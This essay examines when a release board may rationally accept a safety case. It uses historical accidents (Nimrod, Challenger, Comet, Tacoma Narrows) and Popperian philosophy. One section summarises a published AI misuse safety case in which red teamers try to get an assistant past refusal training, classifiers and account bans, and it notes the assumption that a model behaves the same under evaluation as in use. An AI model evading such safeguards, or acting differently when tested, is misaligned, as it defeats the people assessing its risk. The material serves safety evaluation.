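# When is it rational to accept a safety case, given objections nobody has raised yet?

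## Safety cases, acceptance and objections

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft, and since about 2024 AI companies and government institutes have been drafting them for AI models. The acceptor, a person or body, reads the case and decides whether the system may run, knowing only the objections raised so far. There may be others that nobody has raised, and some of those may be good. The problem is to say when it is rational to accept a safety case despite that possibility.

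*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, where 167 people died. Until 1974, British safety law was largely prescriptive. After an accident, regulators required a specific measure against the risk it had revealed. According to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, such rules could not keep pace with technology. A 1974 law set goals instead, and safety cases, which the nuclear industry had used since 1965, spread as a way for operators to show that they had met those goals.

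A safety case can contain the same tests as a checklist of required tests, but an omitted hazard has different consequences in each. A plant that passes every test on a checklist has complied, even if the list omits a hazard, and anyone who points out the omission is criticising the people who wrote the list. In a safety case, the operator claims that the plant is safe, so the omission counts against the operator's own argument. A safety case lets the operator choose methods that suit the system, but any hazard can then be grounds for an objection, including one that nobody has thought of yet.

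The operator usually writes the safety case, or at least answers for it, because whoever runs a system is thought to understand it best. Offshore, a single duty holder submits the case for each installation, and HSE (the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator) must accept it before a new production platform may operate. After that, the duty holder must re-examine the whole case and send in a summary at least every five years (HSE, *Thorough Reviews*). Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that assessors review what the developers submitted rather than rebuild the case, though they may commission independent analyses. So an acceptor normally starts from the developer's own list of dangers.

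### Claims, argument and evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical computer systems, divide a safety case into claims, argument and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, and the top claim states the safety property that the case has to establish. Evidence consists of observations from test campaigns, inspections and analyses. The argument connects the claims to the evidence in steps. Each step derives a parent claim from the subclaims beneath it, and the lowest claims rest on evidence or explicit assumptions.

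Suppose the top claim is that a hospital lift is safe for moving patients. The author might split it by hazard: the car will not fall, the doors will not close on anyone, and a power cut will not trap a patient. Each subclaim gets its own evidence, but together they imply the top claim only if there are no other hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby call this extra premise a side-claim, and they suggest supporting it with evidence that somebody diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This is evidence about the search, and even a diligent search can miss hazards. An objection that nobody has thought of will often be to a side-claim of this sort.

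Evidence needs interpreting too, and Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what was measured from what the author wants to conclude from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, where returning planes had 1.11 bullet holes per square foot, rather than the fuselage, where they had 1.73. The count covered only planes that had survived, so the lower figure for the engines suggested that planes hit there had not come back.

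Testing alone would take too long to show that an airliner is safe enough. Its most serious failures have to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the best estimate is a 50% chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing. On that basis, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate, testing alone would take about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years. Certifiers need far less testing because knowing how engineers designed and checked the system already gives them reasons for confidence, which the safety case's argument sets out.

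Positive reasons to believe a system is safe are harder to find for AI models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that older safety-case practice relies on well-specified boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, which generative AI lacks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that the AI literature ends up presenting a model as safe because its developer cannot find anything wrong with it at release. By contrast, they argue, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the case. If they are right, AI safety cases have to rely far more on reviewers raising no objections than aviation safety cases do, because aviation also has a positive account of why failures should not occur.

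### Accepting a claim and believing it

To accept a claim is to decide to treat it as true when acting. The philosopher L. J. Cohen distinguished acceptance from belief in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He held that belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, whereas acceptance is a voluntary, all-or-nothing policy of using a proposition as a premise when deciding what to do or think. He asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors cannot help believing or what they choose to accept. A juror might feel sure the defendant is guilty because of something she read in the newspaper, and still be right to acquit on the evidence heard in court.

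Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, added that acceptance is relative to a context. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition for one purpose and not for another. He denied that such acceptance is mere supposition or pretence. *Knowledge and acceptance* (Heil 2023) gives examples of a soldier and a physician. The soldier doubts that he will survive the day but accepts that he will, because he has to plan the day's fighting. The physician is unsure what disease a patient has but accepts the most likely diagnosis so that treatment can begin.

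A regulator or release board is in much the same position as the physician. Its members may have different degrees of confidence, even after discussion, but the board must give a single yes or no. That decision applies to a stated use, so the board might reasonably accept a claim for a small trial that it would refuse for a general release. It must also give reasons that others can check, which nobody can demand for an involuntary feeling. Belief still matters, because a board whose members all thought the top claim was probably false would struggle to defend accepting it.

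The board also cannot accept a claim just because it is convenient. Heil imagines an engineer who designs a particle collider using Newtonian mechanics because he hates difficult calculations. His colleagues can fault him, since he did not know that the results would be precise enough. Heil proposes that one may accept a proposition for a given purpose if and only if one knows that relying on it optimally serves that purpose. This seems too strict for a release board, which will rarely *know* that relying on a safety claim is better than waiting another month. But Heil's condition has the right focus, because the board does need good grounds for thinking that acting on the claim is the better course, and a flaw nobody has mentioned can make it the worse course as easily as a well-known one.

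### Objections and defeaters

An objection is a reason to think that a claim is false or that the argument for it fails. Many objections are correct but harmless, as when a reviewer finds a mislabelled graph and the author relabels it. An objection is cogent if it is good enough to make acceptance unreasonable until it is answered. A cogent objection need not be correct. A report that the lift's cable has frayed should keep patients out of the lift until someone has checked, even if the cable turns out to be fine.

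Epistemologists, and more recently safety engineers, call an objection that removes the justification for a claim a "defeater". Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds: rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the conclusion is false, and undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the inference to the conclusion but not to think the conclusion is false.

A woman at a bus stop reads on the timetable that a bus leaves at 9:10 and concludes that one is coming. If a neighbour tells her that the drivers are on strike, she has a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that no bus is coming. If she notices instead that the timetable expired in March, she has an undercutting defeater. There may still be a 9:10 bus, but the timetable no longer gives her a reason to expect it. Undercutting defeaters are probably easier to miss in a safety review, because people looking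 for objections to "this system is safe" tend to look for ways in which it is dangerous and can overlook problems with the evidence, such as an out-of-date test report.

Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. In an example of Pollock's, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not. Then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent, and the original conclusion is justified again.

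Bloomfield and Rushby organise the review of a safety case in a similar way. A reviewer attaches a doubt to part of the argument, and nobody may count the argument as sound while the doubt is open. The developers can close the doubt by showing that it is mistaken, by changing the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or by judging the flaw insignificant and recording it as a residual doubt. An objection is unresolved until they have done one of these. A case with no unresolved objections may therefore still have residual doubts, which a careful acceptor will want to read.

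### What a red team does

A red team is a group of people assigned to attack a system or the safety case for it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a red team might work on an AI assistant that could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, and account bans.

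First, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests representing what such a novice would need. Each member of the red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil the requests, in any order and with any wording. The developer grades every response on a scale from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion. It adjusts these curves for safeguards that it tested separately, such as account bans, and then combines the curves. Finally, it uses another model to estimate how many would-be attackers would spend the time required, and so how much harm to expect.

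The curves are measurements, and they support a claim about safety only together with other claims, which Clymer and colleagues list. The red team's members must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and they must have competitive resources and good incentives. The model must behave the same way during the evaluation as it will in use. Evidence that the red team was bored or badly paid would be an undercutting defeater, because it would make the curves a less reliable indication of whether anyone can get past the safeguards, without showing that anyone can.

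A red-team sign-off, unlike a set of curves, is a statement by people assigned to attack the system or its safety case that they have no unresolved objection to the system's use. Taken literally, this is a statement about the reviewers. They looked for objections, and any they found have been resolved. The statement remains true even if they missed a cogent objection, and it doesn't specify what they examined or how thoroughly.

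### A release decision

A developer wants to release a model. The top claim of its safety case is that the model's safeguards will keep serious misuse below a stated limit for six months. Three review teams examine the case, and none has an unresolved objection. May the release board accept the case?

The six-month period matters because a claim about it also covers ways of evading safeguards that nobody had invented when the three teams did their work. By contrast, in the safety case that Clymer and colleagues sketch, the red team keeps working after release, and the developer has to bound the risk only about a month ahead, the time it allows itself to correct a problem.

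If the board waited for every possible objection, it would never decide, because it can't prove that any list of objections is complete, and a fourth team might always find another. But if it counted only the objections someone has stated, a developer who wants a quick release would have reason to show the safety case to as few people as possible, give them little time, and prefer incurious teams to excellent ones.

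The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes two views of what a defeater is. Some epistemologists take it to be a fact, whether or not anyone is aware of it, and others take it to be a mental state of the person who holds the belief. On the first view, a flaw the board has never heard of can prevent it from knowing that the safeguards will hold, even though it may be reasonable in thinking they will. On the second, such a flaw cannot count against the board's belief. Gilbert Harman described a case that does not fit either view well. You saw your friend Donald off to Italy for the summer, and he is there. As a trick, he has arranged for you to receive letters claiming that he is in San Francisco, and two of them are lying unopened in your pile of mail. Some philosophers would say that you do not know where Donald is, because evidence against your belief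 is so close at hand. Whether or not they are right, it would be strange if you could improve your position by having your mail stopped.

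## Four ways an objection can be absent from a decision

In Harman's example, somebody has written the objection down and it has got as far as your pile of mail. Other objections reach the acceptor and then lie there without an answer, and others have never occurred to anyone. It is worth separating four situations, because an acceptor can do something different about each:

- The objection is *unanswered*. The acceptor has it, perhaps somewhere in a long document, but nobody has resolved it.
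- The objection is *undelivered*. Somebody knows it, but it has not reached the acceptor.
- The objection is *overlooked*. Nobody has stated it, although the methods of the time would have found it.
- The objection is *out of reach*. Nobody could have found it with the concepts and methods of the time.

An unraised objection is a cogent objection that nobody has put to the acceptor. Undelivered, overlooked and out-of-reach objections are all unraised. An unanswered objection has been raised, but it is absent from the decision in practice if the acceptor goes ahead as though somebody had dealt with it.

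### Nimrod: hazards left open

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and met a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The fleet's safety case should have dealt with this danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. A Ministry of Defence project team had to accept BAE's work and then finish the case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

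The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These percentages can't be added because the two groups overlap. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was in both.

An open hazard like H73, which nobody had properly assessed, is an undercutting defeater because the safety argument depends on somebody having assessed every listed hazard.

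The objection seems better described as unanswered than as undelivered. BAE Systems deliberately concealed from its customer how many hazards were still open, but the project team had BAE's reports and did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of them. The project team later graded H73 "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate, so the objection seems to have remained unanswered even after the form was filled in.

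Without knowing anything about hot pipes, the team could have read the reports, counted the open hazards and refused to sign until BAE Systems had closed them or explained why they did not matter. It could also have asked the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped draw up the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. He said the handover was a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Many of those involved saw the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of flying behind it was safe anyway.

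Haddon-Cave was sure that a proper assessment of H73 would have saved the aircraft. George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", and that the team had missed it because of mistakes in the hazard assessment, Army Technology reported. They are probably right, but both were speaking after the fire. The criticism of the project team doesn't depend on this, because an acceptor should not sign off a safety case with 40% of its hazards open, even if those hazards all later turn out to be harmless.

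### Challenger: an objection that stopped two levels short

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster motor contractor, had argued against launching because cold rubber would seal the joint more slowly. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces their objection almost hour by hour.

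Approval for a launch passed through four levels. Contractors, at Level IV, certified their parts to project managers at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, was at Level I.

At about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, Robert Ebeling of Thiokol called a meeting of engineers in Utah because he had heard how cold it was going to be. By 5:45, Thiokol was on the phone with Level III managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. One of them, Judson Lovingood, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call and thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into.

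A longer teleconference began at 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's people then left the line for about half an hour to confer. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two of the engineers, kept objecting. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 Thiokol came back and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

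Half an hour later Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, called Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea. He didn't mention the O-rings, which he considered a resolved Level III issue. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then settled it. Lucas was outside the launch chain and did not pass this on. At 9 the senior managers met and discussed ice on the launch pad. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

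So the objection had been raised with Mulloy and Reinartz, and Thiokol's management had answered it poorly, but for Moore it was undelivered. Which description fits depends on whose decision one is judging and on the date. In the Rogers Commission's account of the joint's earlier history, managers first failed to recognise the design as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

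The answer was poor because the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Contractors normally had to show NASA that they were ready to fly. Lund testified that Thiokol's people found themselves trying to prove that evening that the motor would not work, and they could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, told Boisjoly that no such proof was possible. Five of the seals held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

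Moore could hardly have asked about a problem he had never heard of. On the afternoon before the launch, the managers had told everyone to call if any problem came up, but this general request did not work. Moore and Aldrich lacked a rule about what others had to pass on. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of O-ring erosion, and Mulloy had waived it for six launches in a row without either of them knowing. Marshall did not class the erosion as an anomaly, so there were no anomaly reports either. At every stage, the objection went no higher because someone lower down thought it had been dealt with.

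Sending every problem upwards would have overwhelmed Aldrich, and Mulloy had a point when he said that his level settled many problems without involving anyone above. It would have been enough here to require only that the people deciding on the launch be told whenever a contractor had recommended against it, even if the contractor had since changed its mind.

It is less clear that Moore would have stopped the launch. The Rogers Commission's chapter on the decision begins by calling a launch "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts, but its first finding is only that the launch "might not have occurred" when it did. The weaker claim is better supported. Lucas testified that he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. But he had been told that some people at Thiokol initially recommended against launching below 53°F,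 and a signed page from Thiokol's management had reassured him.

### Comet: a test that strengthened what it tested

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954 because of metal fatigue in their pressurised cabins. Metal that easily bears a load once can crack after bearing it thousands of times, and a cabin is pressurised and depressurised on every flight.

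De Havilland had tested for this by putting a front section of fuselage through 16,000 cycles of working pressure, more than the 10,000 that Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* gives as the target for the aircraft's safe life. But the company had already tested the same section for strength, at about twice the working pressure. A letter in IMechE's *Readers letters* explains that this earlier test had relieved stress concentrations around the cabin's openings, so the fatigue test did not represent what an airliner would go through.

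Stress in a pressurised cabin is highest at the edges of openings such as windows and hatches. When de Havilland raised the pressure far above normal, the metal at these edges stretched permanently, while the metal further away stretched only elastically. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the edges, leaving them in compression. Later cycles at working pressure had to overcome that compression before they could pull the metal apart, so cracks took much longer to start than they would in the Comets that carried passengers, none of which had ever been to such a pressure.

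After the crashes, investigators took a Comet out of service and built a water tank around it. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes how they also filled the cabin with water and repeatedly pumped in more until the pressure matched that of flight. Water compresses far less than air, so a burst would be less violent. The fuselage failed at the corner of an escape-hatch window.

| Fuselage | Pressure cycles |
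|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, after the earlier overpressure | more than 16,000 |
| Comet from service, retested in the tank | 3,060 (1,230 in flight, 1,830 in the tank) |
| First Comet to crash | 1,290 |
| Second Comet to crash | 900 |

The test section lasted over 12 times as long as one of the lost aircraft and almost 18 times as long as the other. Overpressure can explain only part of the gap, since the Comet in the tank also lasted more than twice as long as either lost aircraft. Fatigue life varies a good deal between aircraft of the same design. A lawyer at the inquiry pressed Percy Walker, the scientist in charge of aircraft structures at Farnborough, on this point. The cabin in the tank had lasted the equivalent of at least 9,000 flying hours, and the lawyer asked whether that test alone would have led Walker to predict a failure at 2,700 hours, roughly what one of the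 lost Comets had flown (Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*).

Still, a fuselage without the earlier overpressure would probably have failed far short of 10,000 cycles in a fatigue test, which would have been reason enough to withhold approval. The objection to the original test was another undercutting one, a reason to ignore the 16,000 cycles. It required no new physics, since gunmakers had for decades deliberately overpressured barrels to leave the metal in compression and make them last longer. The certifying authority could have asked what else the test section had been through, and then asked for a test on a fresh one. That would have been expensive but possible, so this objection counts as overlooked.

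Airlines stopped flying Comets after the January crash, then decided to resume on 23 March, before investigators had established its cause. The second aircraft crashed on 8 April. By then anyone could object that we did not know why the first one broke up, and nobody had answered that objection.

### Tacoma Narrows: was the objection out of reach?

The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading authority on suspension bridges. His calculations treated wind as a steady sideways push, and the bridge could withstand a much harder push than it got that day. But the deck began to twist, and the twisting changed the airflow around it in a way that added energy to the motion until the deck tore apart. Bridge engineers had no theory of this effect, so this looks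 like a case where the objection was out of reach.

The federal board of engineers that investigated took roughly that view in 1941. It found the design sound by the standards of the time, because engineers had not realised that forces known to have destroyed small, light bridges could endanger such a large one.

But the profession did know about the small, light bridges. Wind wrecked part of the Brighton Chain Pier in 1836 and damaged the Menai bridge in Wales in 1839. In 1854 it destroyed the Wheeling bridge in West Virginia, whose span of 1,010 feet had been the longest in the world, and a witness described the deck twisting before it fell. Builders responded with heavier, stiffer decks. Moisseiff's generation used better mathematics to show that the weight of a long bridge and its cables limits how far a steady load can bend it. Designers therefore made decks lighter, gradually removing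 the protection their predecessors had added. The Tacoma deck was 39 feet wide, with solid girders only 8 feet deep, on a main span of 2,800 feet.

Theodore Condron, an engineer who reviewed the plans for a federal lender, objected beforehand that the bridge deck was too narrow for its length and suggested making it 52 feet wide. He gave way because of Moisseiff's reputation. His objection wasn't the right one, since he was worried about sideways bending rather than twisting, but following his advice might have helped.

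The owner also had four months of evidence after the bridge opened. The deck moved up and down so visibly that people called it Galloping Gertie. F. B. Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, tested models of the bridge and by early November was recommending holes in the girders or curved plates to smooth the airflow. The owner was considering these repairs when the bridge fell, and could reasonably have closed it in strong winds until they were finished. Before construction, the owner could have asked Moisseiff why the old failures did not apply to a deck more slender than any before it.

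### Where "overlooked" ends and "out of reach" begins

Whether anyone could have raised the Tacoma objection in 1938 depends largely on how it is worded. Anyone with a history of engineering could have said that wind had destroyed suspension bridges before. But that objection counts equally against every suspension bridge, including those still standing, so it cannot be enough to make acceptance unreasonable. A prediction that this deck would twist in a 42-mile-an-hour wind, and that the twisting would feed itself, would have been enough, but nobody had made it and probably nobody could have.

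An intermediate version of the objection is that nobody has shown that this deck, lighter and narrower for its length than any earlier one, will not move as the deck at Wheeling did. It is specific to the bridge and needs no theory of twisting. An engineer could have stated it in 1938, and it would have justified a wind-tunnel test or a stiffer deck. Worded this way, the Tacoma Narrows objection counts as overlooked, despite the federal board's verdict. The board was right that the mechanism was unfamiliar to bridge engineers, but an acceptor can see a gap in an argument without knowing the mechanism of the failure.

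Similarly, a doctor in the 1840s could not have objected that unwashed hands carry bacteria into a maternity ward, because nobody had the germ theory of disease needed to state that objection. Yet in 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis compared the death rates of two wards in Vienna and worked out that doctors were carrying something harmful from the dissecting room.

"The methods of the time" also doesn't specify whose methods count. Aircraft engineers in the 1930s already studied how airflow can make wings twist until they break, and gunmakers understood what overpressure does to metal. Whether those methods were available to bridge builders and airliner designers depends on how far we expect people to look outside their own trade. The phrase also doesn't specify how much work we expect them to do. A method that would find a flaw in an afternoon and one that would find it with luck in five years are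 both available in a sense, but they differ in detection probability, the chance that a given review finds a flaw of a given kind if it exists. An objection is strictly out of reach only if that chance was zero for every review that people could have carried out, and few documented accidents are likely to meet that standard.

### Hindsight

Knowing about an accident makes the objection to the earlier decision seem easier to find than it was. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the war ended, with a different ending for each, and told another group no ending. People who heard an ending rated it as more likely than people who heard none did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

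Hindsight can also distort inquiries. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Rogers Commission as concluding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Charts and memos from before the launch can establish what they knew. Hindsight is most likely to distort the judgment of what they *should* have known, because that requires imagining how the evidence looked before anyone knew which part of it mattered.

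Hindsight can easily affect how we judge the Comet's approval. Suppose de Havilland had tested an ordinary fuselage and it had lasted 3,060 cycles. To allow for variation between aircraft, a cautious engineer might have divided by four and approved 765 flights, fewer than either lost aircraft made. Dividing by two would have given 1,530, and both aircraft would have crashed within the approved life. The main reason for preferring four here is that we know when the aircraft crashed, so we can't conclude that any competent engineer would have chosen it.

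One partial safeguard against hindsight is to state what the acceptor should have done without mentioning the accident. "Do not sign off a safety case with 40% of its hazards open" passes, but "look harder at H73" does not, because H73 was one of many entries. "Fatigue-test a fuselage with the same history as the ones in service" also passes, although a test article differs from a production aircraft in many ways and it is easier to see afterwards which difference mattered. For Tacoma, "find out how earlier bridges of this type failed before building a lighter one" passes. "Test a model for twisting" is more doubtful, since it already includes part of what the collapse revealed.

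Hindsight can also make a bad decision look good. In January 1985, a year before Challenger was lost, another shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F. Boisjoly examined the boosters afterwards and found "jet black" grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first seal. The crew returned safely, and no presidential commission investigated who had approved the launch.

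## The Popperian rule: accept what has survived criticism

Someone at NASA could have counted that safe return in January 1985 as evidence that shuttles can launch in the cold. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that no number of such successes establishes a general claim, and that we should look at how hard people have tried to find fault with the claim. His followers derived a rule from this, which is roughly to accept whatever has survived serious criticism. The rule seems well suited to an acceptor who can't prove that a list of objections is complete, because it doesn't require such a proof.

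Popper started from a different problem. He recalled that in 1919 he wanted to know what makes a theory scientific, rather than what makes it true or acceptable (Popper, 1962).

### Why successes do not add up to a proof

The claim that all swans are white covers every swan, past and future, so no list of observed white swans implies it, but one black swan shows that it is false. Popper concluded that observations can refute a general claim but can't prove one.

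Many philosophers conceded this and hoped that the white swans at least made the claim probable. Popper denied that too, and one of his arguments is mathematical. Suppose each swan has a 99% chance of being white, whatever colour the others are. The chance that 1,000 swans are all white is then 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. For a claim about an unlimited number of swans, the chance shrinks to zero. Evidence can't raise it from there, because Bayes' theorem gives

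*P*(claim, given evidence) = *P*(claim) × *P*(evidence, given claim) / *P*(evidence),

and if *P*(claim) is zero, so is the result.

The weak point is the phrase "whatever colour the others are", which assumes that the colour of one swan is no evidence of the colour of the next. Given that assumption, a thousand white swans can't support a claim about the rest. But anyone who thinks we learn about unseen swans from seen ones will reject the assumption.

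The argument also doesn't apply to most safety claims. "The safeguards will keep serious misuse below a stated limit for six months" covers a limited period and a limited number of attacks, so its probability need not be zero. Popper's point about proof still applies, because no test result from the spring implies that the safeguards will hold in the autumn.

### Corroboration

Popper thought we should ask what tests a hypothesis has withstood, not how probable it is. What he called its degree of corroboration is a report on how well it has stood up to criticism up to a given date, taking into account how severe the tests were.

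In 1919, astronomers measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted about twice as much bending as Newton's, so the measurement could have refuted Einstein's theory. The result agreed with his prediction and so corroborated the theory. A prediction that the sun would rise the next day would not have corroborated it, because Newton's theory predicted that too.

Popper wrote that we choose the theory that "best holds its own in competition with other theories". *A check on the problem re corroboration and confirmation* (2013), which quotes the passage, adds that for Popper the purpose of testing depends on the situation, such as whether people need a theory for a practical application or are deciding what to research next.

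Corroboration describes a theory's past performance. Popper insisted that it does not indicate how the theory will perform in future, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that inductive reasoning, which moves from observed cases to unobserved ones, plays no role in his account of how to choose theories. A release board needs to know about the next six months, so a record of failed attacks is useful to it only if the record has some bearing on future attacks.

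### The survival rule

The survival rule says that an acceptor may accept a claim at a given time if, by that time:

1. people have seriously criticised the claim, and
2. no known cogent objection to it remains.

The word "may" makes the rule a permission, so someone can follow it and still wait to accept the safety case. The rule also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts or which standards determine whether an objection is cogent.

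You can rationally accept a claim only if you know of no cogent objections to it, which follows from the meaning of "cogent". Serious criticism isn't necessary for every claim. If you see rain on the window, you can accept that it is raining without first inviting objections. But the claim that a reactor or an AI model is safe goes far beyond anything anyone has observed, so it needs serious criticism before you accept it. This requirement rules out sign-offs like the one on Nimrod, where QinetiQ had no objection to work it had not read.

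There is much more disagreement about whether the two conditions are together *sufficient*, and about what kind of reason, if any, surviving criticism gives us.

### Musgrave: reasons for believing

Alan Musgrave, a student of Popper's, thought that if we try to refute a claim and fail, we have a reason to believe it for the time being, even though we have not shown that it is true. In *Responses*, Musgrave (2006) attacked the assumption, which he called justificationism, that a reason for believing something must also show that it is true, or at least more likely true than not.

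Musgrave's examples include children who believe in Santa Claus. Their parents told them about him, and they are in no position to check, so it is reasonable for them to leave out his supper on Christmas Eve. When they learn the truth, they should conclude that their belief was false, not that it was unreasonable. Adults have less of an excuse, and Musgrave agreed with a critic that someone who could question what he hears, but doesn't bother, can't claim to believe it reasonably. This seems right for acceptors too. A board may have acted reasonably even if the system it approved later fails, but not if it could have examined the safety case and didn't read it.

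It is odd, though, to have a reason to believe that an aircraft is safe that is not evidence that it is safe. Musgrave had earlier offered Pascal's wager as a precedent. The possibility of eternal happiness gives people a reason to believe in God, but it is not evidence that God exists. He admitted that this was an unsavoury example, and a passenger would be right to reject a safety case of that kind. Musgrave's own reason is supposed to be better because it comes from a search for faults in the claim. But if finding no faults is a reason to think that the claim is true, it is hard to see why it isn't also some evidence for the claim. Schramm concluded in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist ‘Induction’* that Musgrave's position is induction after all.

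This would not be much of a problem for a release board, which has no need to avoid induction and wants reasons that bear on whether the safeguards will hold.

### Bartley: staying open to criticism

W. W. Bartley, another of Popper's students, worried about whether rationalists can defend rationalism. In 1945, Popper had considered the traditional view that we should accept only what argument or experience justifies. That view fails its own test, because argument and experience can't justify it without circular reasoning. Popper concluded that people must adopt a rational attitude before any argument can move them, and he called this "an irrational faith in reason".

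Bartley thought this conceded too much, because anyone with an irrational commitment could reply that rationalists have one too. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), he dropped the demand for justification. On his view, a person holds a position rationally if she keeps it open to criticism and it survives severe examination. She can hold rationalism itself this way, without an irrational commitment.

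Bartley's version is more demanding than the survival rule in one respect, because openness is a condition on how people treat a claim. Suppose a developer shows its safety case only to reviewers it has chosen, and answers every failed test by quietly redefining "serious misuse". There may be no outstanding objections, but the developer isn't holding its claim open to criticism. Bartley's condition also applies after acceptance, so a board that has accepted a case must still be willing to withdraw its acceptance, as the airlines should have been when they resumed flying Comets without knowing why the first one broke up.

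Openness to criticism can't replace examination, since a false claim can stay open to criticism for years without anyone criticising it. Whether an examination is severe seems to depend on what it could find. In *Why advocate pancritical rationalism?* (pancritical rationalism is a later name for Bartley's position), Rowbottom and Bueno argue that a critical rationalist can accept that some procedures track the truth, even if she can't justify this to herself, and should try to find out which ones are appropriate.

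### Miller: criticism that only excludes

David Miller, a former research assistant of Popper's, thought that Musgrave had reintroduced justification. *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (Miller 2007) argues that we can use reasoning to criticise a claim but never to justify it, even inconclusively, so a claim gains no support by surviving criticism. In Miller's view, we are rationally free to adopt a claim or not, and are required only to give it up if it fails serious criticism.

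According to Miller (2014), *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, people must accept a hypothesis as a candidate for the truth before they can test it, and it then stays accepted until they reject it. Safety regulation usually works in the opposite order. For example, a new oil platform can't operate until HSE accepts its safety case. The two orders are consistent, because being a candidate for the truth is a much weaker status than having permission to operate. A release board must therefore mean something different by "accepted" than Miller does.

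In Cheyne and Worrall's *Rationality and Reality* (2006), Volker Gadenne, a philosopher at Linz, objected to any critical rationalism that rejects justification. He argued that if nothing justifies any claim, believing a claim is exactly as justified as believing its negation. This is scepticism, and appealing to criticism helps only if criticism can make some beliefs more acceptable than others. Musgrave agreed, and had already written that if Miller's interpretation was correct, critical rationalism was just another name for irrationalism.

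Miller answered Musgrave's version of the charge. He granted that no claim has any justification, but denied that this makes reason useless. Suppose an experiment contradicts theory A but not theory C. We can deduce, without any support for C, that we should not prefer A to C with respect to truth. People can use their own judgment to decide what to adopt, and reason to catch their mistakes. Miller compared the desire for more than this to an addiction that grows stronger the more one tries to satisfy it.

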